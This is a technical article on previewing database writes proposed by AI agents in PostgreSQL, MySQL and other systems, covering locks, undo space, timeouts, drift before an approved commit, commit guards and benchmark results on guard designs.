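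A preview that stays open also delays the cleanup of other sessions' dead rows, because VACUUM can't remove a row version that an open transaction might still need. *All Your GUCs in a Row* explains that once a transaction has written something, VACUUM can't remove any version in that database that died after the transaction began. A preview of a write always meets this condition. If the application updates 500 rows a second, a ten-minute review leaves 300,000 dead versions that VACUUM can't remove. At 204 bytes each, they take up about 61 MB, and they may be in tables the preview never used.

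### Undo and log space in other databases

In InnoDB, a previewed UPDATE takes up space mainly in the undo log. For the change of plan, the log stores only each row's key, its old plan and some bookkeeping data, so at 100 bytes per row it grows by about 100 MB.

InnoDB also keeps undo records after a transaction commits, for as long as an older transaction may need them. A background process called purge then removes them in order. According to AWS, purge works across the whole database, so one long transaction blocks cleanup for all transactions that started after it, even on other tables. Under the default isolation level, a MySQL preview blocks cleanup in this way if it reads its results with a SELECT and then stays open.

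Operators can monitor the backlog through the history list length. MySQL's *InnoDB Purge Configuration* describes a normal length as less than a few thousand, and Hack MySQL's *Transactions and Data Locks* recommends an alert above 100,000. On a database that commits 500 small writes a second, a preview held open for ten minutes would add 300,000 to the length.

Reports in MySQL's bug tracker show how severe this can get, though they concern forgotten transactions in general rather than previews. Bester (2010), in *innodb needs a way to limit consistent read snapshot age*, described a transaction that had been open for 9,256 seconds, more than two and a half hours, while the history list length had reached 87,585. He had seen many such cases, with files that kept growing and all transactions slowing down. He asked for a setting to limit the age of these transactions, and the tracker still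 lists the request for version 9.4. Xu (2025), in *When a large number of undo logs accumulate*, reported that one very old transaction can push the length to hundreds of millions. Purge starts when someone kills the transaction, but it can be slow because InnoDB has to read so many undo records.

Some of the extra disk space can be recovered. *The art of purge* notes that MySQL 8.0 and later automatically shrink the undo files after purging, but unpurged records also enlarge the files that hold the tables.

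Oracle reuses its undo space when it needs room. A large preview fills some of that space, and Oracle may then overwrite old values that another session's long query still needs. That query fails with the error "snapshot too old" (ORA-01555), and it could be part of a nightly report unrelated to the preview.

SQL Server records each change in its transaction log and reserves extra log space for a possible rollback. In a standard installation, it can't reuse any part of the log written since the oldest open transaction began, including other sessions' entries. If a preview stays open until the log fills the disk, nobody can write to the database.

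### When the rollback takes longer than the write

A rollback is almost instant in PostgreSQL, even after a million changes, but MySQL's InnoDB engine has to undo each change. The MySQL manual advises against rolling back huge changes and warns that the rollback can take several times as long as making them.

Suppose the UPDATE of a million customers takes two minutes in each database, and InnoDB needs three times as long to undo it:

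| | PostgreSQL | InnoDB |
|---|---|---|
| UPDATE | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| ROLLBACK | Almost instant | 6 minutes |
| Time until the last lock is free | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the tool server cancels a preview's UPDATE in MySQL after one minute, InnoDB still has to undo that minute's changes, which would take another three minutes at the same ratio. Killing the database process doesn't help, because according to the manual, the rollback starts again when the server restarts. The only good protection is to keep large writes from starting.

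### Why Rails lets teams turn off its sandbox

Ruby on Rails, a web framework, has offered a form of rolled-back preview for years. A developer can open a console in sandbox mode and try out changes to the data. Rails runs the whole session in one transaction and rolls it back when the developer exits.

In 2019, Rails added a setting called `disable_sandbox` that prevents anyone from starting a sandbox console. According to Ruby on Rails' *railties/CHANGELOG.md*, the setting was added because an inactive sandbox console can make the database server run out of memory. The changelog doesn't explain how. In PostgreSQL, row locks are unlikely to be the cause, because PostgreSQL stores them in the rows, not in memory.

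Ruby on Rails also has the opposite setting, `sandbox_by_default`, which opens every console in sandbox mode to prevent accidental writes to production. A sandbox protects the data from the developer's mistakes, but its open transaction can harm everyone else who uses the database. *Avoid rails console sandbox* (2024) treats the harm to other users as the more serious risk. It warns that a sandbox can make an application's queries deadlock or hang, and recommends not using the Rails console in production at all.

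GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, tried sandboxed consoles for its own staff. GitLab's *Sandbox Rails console is annoying* reports that the database ended the session whenever someone paused for too long. Staff investigating faults in production often had to stop and think, so they had to keep sending queries to stay connected. The time limit worked as intended, because the sandbox left its transaction open during those pauses. A tool server that previews one statement and rolls back before it replies doesn't have this problem.

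### Time limits for the preview

PostgreSQL has four time limits that suit a preview. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* lists all of them as off by default.

| Setting | What it limits | Example for previews |
|---|---|---|
| `lock_timeout` | Each wait for a single lock | 500 ms |
| `statement_timeout` | One statement, including its waits | 5 s |
| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` | Each pause between statements | 2 s |
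| `transaction_timeout` | The whole transaction | 10 s |

An administrator can attach them to the role that runs previews, so that they apply to every new connection:

```sql
ALTER ROLE preview_writer SET lock_timeout = '500ms';
ALTER ROLE preview_writer SET statement_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE preview_writer SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '2s';
ALTER ROLE preview_writer SET transaction_timeout = '10s';
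```

With these settings, the ALTER TABLE in the earlier example would time out after half a second, and the website's queries would continue. The preview would fail, but the server could retry it later.

No single limit is enough. `lock_timeout` applies separately to each lock, so an UPDATE that meets 100 locked rows and waits 400 milliseconds for each could spend 40 seconds waiting without exceeding it. `statement_timeout` would stop that UPDATE after five seconds. Neither limit applies between statements, when the tool server is sending nothing. The idle limit covers that time, but it starts again after each statement, so a server that sent a harmless query every second could keep a transaction open forever. `transaction_timeout`, which PostgreSQL introduced in version 17, prevents this by limiting the total duration of the transaction.

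jpka's server sets only a statement timeout, of ten seconds, in its documented configuration. If the server program froze between the DELETE and the ROLLBACK, with its connection still open, PostgreSQL would keep the locks until somebody noticed. Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL services do set an idle limit by default, but it is 24 hours. *All Your GUCs in a Row* suggests five minutes for the whole database and one minute for applications that share connections. A preview that finishes in one tool call can manage with much less.

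Any session can change these settings for itself, so they protect against accidents but not against an agent that can send its own SET commands. The approved write needs different values if it runs longer than a few seconds.

MySQL requires more care because its `max_execution_time` setting applies only to SELECT. The tool server has to time an UPDATE and cancel it from a second connection if it is slow. InnoDB waits 50 seconds for a row lock by default, which the tool server can reduce with `innodb_lock_wait_timeout`. According to MySQL's *InnoDB Error Handling*, reaching this limit normally rolls back only the waiting statement. The transaction stays open and keeps its other locks, so the tool server still has to send ROLLBACK.

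A deadlock, by contrast, makes InnoDB roll back the whole transaction. If the first of two UPDATE statements in a preview ends in a deadlock and the server still sends the second, MySQL commits the second immediately because no transaction is open any more. The server should therefore stop a preview at the first error.

### Stopping large writes before they start

To save the database any work, a row limit has to apply before the write. The server can count the matching rows first and stop as soon as it has found too many:

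```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM (
  SELECT 1 FROM customers
  WHERE last_login < DATE '2025-01-01'
  LIMIT 10001
) AS matches;
```

If the count returns 10,001, the write is above the limit, and the server can refuse it without deleting anything. The count doesn't lock rows or create new row versions, but it can be slow without a suitable index because the database may have to read the whole table. The server should keep the check after the write, since the data can change between the count and the preview, and a count of customers doesn't include the orders that a cascade deletes.

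If a change is meant to affect a million rows, the server can preview it in batches of, say, 5,000 customers and roll back after each one, so nobody waits long for a lock. The total work is the same, but VACUUM can clean up between batches. The preview is less complete, because each rollback removes the previous batch. If customers in two different batches would end up with the same discount code, no single preview would reveal the duplicate. Previewing one batch in full and only counting the rest is often enough. The approved write should then also run in batches, and the server has to record which ones have succeeded.

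Some databases can also give an agent's work a low priority. Cockroach Labs' *CockroachDB MCP Server* describes a tool server that runs queries at "background" priority by default, so that they don't compete with more urgent work. The server also rejects any UPDATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause before it reaches the database. Low priority helps when processors and disks are busy, but it can lengthen waits for locks, because a preview that runs at half speed holds its locks for twice as long.

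### Why a read replica can't run the preview

Many companies have a read replica, a second server that continuously copies changes from the main database and answers queries. A PostgreSQL replica can't run previews, because it accepts only read-only transactions and the previewed UPDATE would fail. The restriction is necessary because a physical replica has to stay identical to the main database, and a preview would write row versions that the main database doesn't have.

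The server can still run the query for 10,001 matches on the replica, where even a slow search of the whole table takes no processing time from the main database. The replica may be a few seconds behind, but that rarely matters for this kind of limit.

A writable copy of the database can run the whole statement without locking or enlarging anything customers use. However, the copy holds older data, and the company has to pay for it and protect the personal information in it. For the change of plan, the team could run the full UPDATE on such a copy during the day to learn how long it takes and which customers it affects. The preview on the live database then needs to cover only one batch.

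## Does an approved preview still hold when the change is committed?

An approved preview may not hold, because most preview tools roll back before anyone reviews the result and run the statement again after approval. Other people and programs can change the data between the preview and the commit of the approved write, and any such change is called drift. A tool server can catch some drift with a commit guard, a check that runs with the approved write and stops it if the relevant data has changed.

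### How 80 cancelled orders become 95

Suppose a shop cancels orders that customers haven't paid for within seven days. An agent proposes this statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE status = 'unpaid' AND created_at < now() - interval '7 days';
```

The preview at 10:00 matches 80 orders, and a manager approves the change at 11:00. Whether the preview still holds depends on what the server did with the transaction during that hour.

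If the server kept the transaction open, it only has to send COMMIT to cancel exactly the 80 orders in the preview. But the transaction has locked those orders since 10:00, so the shop could not record a payment for any of them.

If the server rolled back at 10:00, customers could pay as usual, but the approved UPDATE has to search for matching orders again:

| Time | Event | Matching orders |
|---|---|---|
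| 10:00 | The server previews the UPDATE and rolls back | 80 |
| 10:20 | Five of the customers have paid | 75 |
| 11:00 | Another 20 orders have passed the seven-day limit | 95 |
| 11:00 | The manager approves, and the server runs the UPDATE | 95 cancelled |

The manager approved 80 cancellations and got 95, including 20 orders that weren't in the preview.

Part of this drift happened because `now()` returned a later time in the second run. If the agent sends the cutoff as a fixed date and time, the 20 newer orders don't match, and the server cancels 75. A fixed cutoff doesn't help when an order starts to match for another reason, such as a bounced payment.

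The server can also save the ids of the 80 orders and limit the approved write to them:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = ANY($1) AND status = 'unpaid';
```

This cancels the 75 orders that were in the preview and are still unpaid. It works well when the rows are independent. If they depend on each other, like the two entries of a bookkeeping transfer, the server should stop the whole write when any of them has changed.

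### What a commit guard can compare

A guard can compare more or less of what the preview recorded. Each kind of check misses something:

| Check | Result in the example | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same statement and parameters | Allows the write | Any change in the data |
| Same number of rows | Stops it | Five customers pay and five other orders pass the limit, so the count is still 80 |
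| Same row keys | Stops it | A customer adds a $4,000 sofa to an unpaid order |
| Same values in those rows | Stops it | A colleague puts an order on hold, agrees to a later payment date by phone and sets the order back to unpaid |
| Same row versions | Stops it | A colleague records the later payment date in another table |
| A stated condition is still true | Depends on the condition | A bank transfer that has arrived but that nobody has entered yet |

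A plan token covers only the first row of the table. PerSQL's *Propose / apply* describes a web API with an expiring, single-use token. The server estimates the effect of a simple DELETE by counting the matching rows with a SELECT, which gives 248,912 rows in the example provided.

For the check on row versions, PostgreSQL has a hidden column called `xmin`, which holds the number of the transaction that wrote the current version of a row. The server can save it before running the previewed UPDATE:

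```sql
SELECT id, xmin FROM orders
WHERE status = 'unpaid' AND created_at < now() - interval '7 days';
```

An order that somebody changed and then changed back has its old values but a new `xmin`.

Stricter checks also stop more writes unnecessarily. Suppose a warehouse program updates the "last viewed" time on orders, and each of the 80 orders has a 1% chance of such an update during the review. The chance that at least one changes is about 55%, so a check on row versions would stop more than half of these approved writes.

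The guard can still fail if the server checks the orders in one statement and cancels them in another, because a customer can pay in between. The server can instead put the check in the UPDATE's WHERE clause. If another session is changing the same order, PostgreSQL waits for it to finish and, at the default isolation level, tests the condition again on the new version of the row. Alternatively, the server can run the write first, which locks the rows, and then compare them with the preview before choosing COMMIT or ROLLBACK.

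### How sw-postgres-mcp checks for changed rows

jpka's server makes its comparison after the second run of an UPDATE or DELETE, using a digest of the affected rows. If the digest differs from the preview's, the server refuses to commit and returns the error `ROWSET_CHANGED`. In the example, it would cancel none of the 95 orders.

The manager could not have taken an hour, though, because the plan token expires after 60 seconds by default. An expired plan disappears from the approval page, and the waiting `execute_plan` call fails. An operator can extend the expiry time, but that also gives the data more time to change. The server keeps pending plans only in memory, so a restart discards them and the agent has to preview those writes again.

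A short expiry makes drift less likely but doesn't detect it. In the example, 25 relevant changes occurred in an hour. If they came at random moments, a 60-second wait would still have about a 34% chance of including at least one.

The digest can cause false alarms. Many tables have a trigger that stores the current time in an `updated_at` column whenever a row changes. According to jpka's documentation, updates run with `RETURNING *`, which returns every column. If the digest covers all of them, it includes a different time in the second run than in the preview. The server would then presumably refuse every UPDATE on such a table, even when nobody else has touched the rows. Values that change between runs are the documented reason for not comparing inserts on tables with generated columns, but the documentation doesn't mention the same problem for updates. An operator can check for it by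 updating one unimportant row. As with generated ids, a tool can avoid the problem by not comparing that column. Deletions aren't affected, because RETURNING gives the stored values of a deleted row.

The digest can also miss a change that matters, because `RETURNING *` gives only an UPDATE's new values. Suppose the agent closes expired trials, and during the review a colleague marks account 2 as "suspended" because of fraud. The second run sets the account to "closed", as the preview did, so the returned row is the same and the suspension is lost. On PostgreSQL 18 or later, a tool can prevent this by including the old values in the digest. The digest also leaves out rows deleted by a cascade, so if the eight test customers place new orders during the review, deleting the customers can delete those orders without changing the digest.

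Inserts skip the check because they don't match any existing rows, but they can still become outdated. If an agent proposes a $50 credit for a customer's complaint and a colleague enters the same credit during the review, the customer receives $100. A uniqueness rule on the complaint number would stop the second credit.

The check doesn't cover schema changes because DDL doesn't return rows. A reviewer might approve dropping a table because it is empty, and an application might then write 2,000 rows to it before the commit. To avoid deleting those rows, a server could lock the table in the approved transaction, count its rows again and drop it only if the count is still zero.

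### Comparing guards with ShiftGuard

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different guards distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, has sixteen operations an agent might perform on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. The first version, from September 2026, used only a simulator. A later revision added tests on PostgreSQL 18.1, where each operation changes one row.

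One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, for wider use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its row has version 17. Before the agent writes, another program makes one of these changes:

| Change | Row version afterward | Is promotion still safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | No |
| An audit counter goes up | 18 | Yes |
| A monitoring note appears in another table | 17 | Yes |

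In the main test, the researchers scripted the agent's proposals and timed the other program's change to fall in the gap before the write, or between a separate check and the write. Each guard went through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one, and 320 had no change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes in harmful races | Writes blocked in harmless races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 0 |
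| Separate check before the write | 1,600 | 0 |
| Block if anything has changed | 0 | 1,600 |
| Block if the row's version has changed | 0 | 1,280 |
| Safety condition inside the write | 0 | 0 |
| Permission check in another system, then a conditional write | 320 | 0 |

Without a guard, every harmful race led to an unsafe write, and these writes occurred in 45.5% of all trials. The version check prevented all of them but also blocked 80% of the harmless races. The condition check prevented all of them and blocked no harmless races. It was a single UPDATE whose WHERE clause required, for example, that the snapshot had passed validation and that nobody had promoted it yet.

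These percentages depend on the mix of races the researchers chose. Four of the five kinds of harmless change raised the row's version, so a version check had to block 80% of those cases. The test shows which changes each guard catches, but not how often such changes occur in practice.

A second test with random timing gives some idea of how much the gap matters. Up to 16 other programs changed rows while the agents waited up to 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. In the busiest setting, when 10% of the changes were harmless, unguarded writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts. The separate check had failed in every harmful race when the researchers forced the timing, but its gap is so short that it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts in this test, so a developer could easily test such a check and never see it fail.

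As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of all attempts that the version check blocked unnecessarily rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. A person reviewing a preview needs far longer than 0.3 seconds, so a version check on a busy table could stop a large share of approved writes.

ShiftGuard doesn't test rolled-back previews or human reviewers, and its single-row operations are simpler than an UPDATE of 80 orders. The same researchers wrote the guards and the program that judged the results, though they wrote that program's rules separately from the guards.

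### Why the model shouldn't supply the version number

A version check requires a record of which version the agent saw. The server can record the version when it answers the agent's query, or the agent can include it in the proposed write. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on 3,456 proposals from three small language models. No unsafe writes got through when the server recorded the version, but 4.9% of the proposals led to unsafe writes when the models supplied it.

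The failure is easy to reproduce by hand. The agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. Meanwhile the snapshot fails validation, which raises its version to 18. The guard compares 18 with 18 and allows the promotion.

All the unsafe writes in this set came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. In separate runs with Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of unsafe writes was 14.8% in one set and 31.7% in another. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the version number correctly and stayed at or below 1.1%.

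The largest model had 31 billion parameters, and all the models ran in compressed form on the researchers' own hardware. The leading models of late 2026 probably copy numbers more reliably. But the server already has the correct version, so there is no reason to depend on the model for it. The same applies to a preview's saved ids and row counts.

### Hazards outside the stated condition

A condition check protects only against what its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards that their conditions didn't mention:

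- another job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete
- an approval expires before the agent grants the role
- someone promotes a newer snapshot first
- another program is already replacing the same credential
- the quota for extra workers runs out.

The condition check let all five through in each of their 20 trials. The version check stopped the three that changed the agent's row, but it missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database recorded in other tables.

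Mistakes in a condition had similar effects. When the researchers removed the part about permissions, or used an outdated copy of the permissions, every harmful permission change got through.

They then tried to repair the guard for deleting files. The deletion only marks the file's row as deleted, so an ordinary foreign key would not prevent it. Each version of the guard ran 100 times in each situation:

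| Guard | Unsafe deletions if the other job has committed | Unsafe deletions if the other job is still committing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the file's row only | 100 | 100 |
| Also searches the table of references | 0 | 100 |
| Locks the file's row, then searches in a new statement | 0 | 0 |

The middle guard fails in the last column because the deletion can miss a reference that the other job has just committed. The job locks the file's row and adds the reference. The deletion then starts, waits for the lock, and continues once the job has committed, but its search of the reference table can still use the data from when the statement began, before the reference was visible. A new statement that starts after the wait finds the reference. The extra lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

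The shop could protect its payment agreements in the same way:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE id = ANY($1) ORDER BY id FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = ANY($1) AND status = 'unpaid' AND NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM payment_plans p WHERE p.order_id = orders.id);
COMMIT;
```

This works only if every program that adds a payment plan also locks the order first. If `payment_plans` has a foreign key to `orders`, PostgreSQL takes a suitable lock automatically when a program inserts a plan.

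### What to tell the agent after a refusal

A guard that stops a write has to return some explanation, and its wording affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 cases in which a guard had blocked a write that was no longer safe, and counted how often the models tried it again:

| Information after the block | Repeated the unsafe write |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
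| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

A tool server should therefore report how the rows have changed. For the unpaid orders, it could report that five orders are now paid and 20 new ones match. Whatever the agent decides, the server should require a new preview, and a new approval if the first write needed one.

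### Why stricter isolation can't connect two transactions

Running both the preview and the approved write under Serializable doesn't prevent drift. In the shop, the preview, the five payments and the cancellation of 95 orders already ran one at a time. That satisfies Serializable, so PostgreSQL doesn't return a serialization error. Repeatable Read doesn't help either, because its snapshot lasts only until the preview is rolled back.

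Stricter isolation does protect the approved transaction itself. If the server reads the orders again, checks them and then cancels them, Serializable protects against changes other programs make between the check and the write. This protection extends to checks on other tables, as long as every program that writes to them also uses Serializable. In the forced races, a Serializable transaction with such a check allowed no unsafe writes and blocked no harmless ones. It retried whenever another program had changed the row, and its median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the condition check. Locking the row before the check was equally safe, but it made the other program wait.

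PostgreSQL also allows a compromise in which the preview and the approved write share one transaction without holding row locks during the review:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SAVEPOINT preview;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE status = 'unpaid' AND created_at < now() - interval '7 days'
RETURNING id;
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT preview;
-- the manager reviews the 80 orders, then the server runs:
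UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE status = 'unpaid' AND created_at < now() - interval '7 days';
COMMIT;
```

Rolling back to the savepoint releases the locks, so customers can pay during the review. But the transaction keeps its snapshot, and `now()` still returns the time when the transaction began, so the second UPDATE matches the same 80 orders and excludes the 20 newer ones. Because five customers have paid, PostgreSQL stops the UPDATE with a serialization error, and the server has to start again with a new preview. If none of the 80 orders had changed, the UPDATE would have cancelled only those 80.

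This method doesn't detect a new payment plan in another table. It also occupies a connection for the whole review and delays VACUUM throughout the database, so it suits a review that takes a minute or two much better than one that takes an hour.
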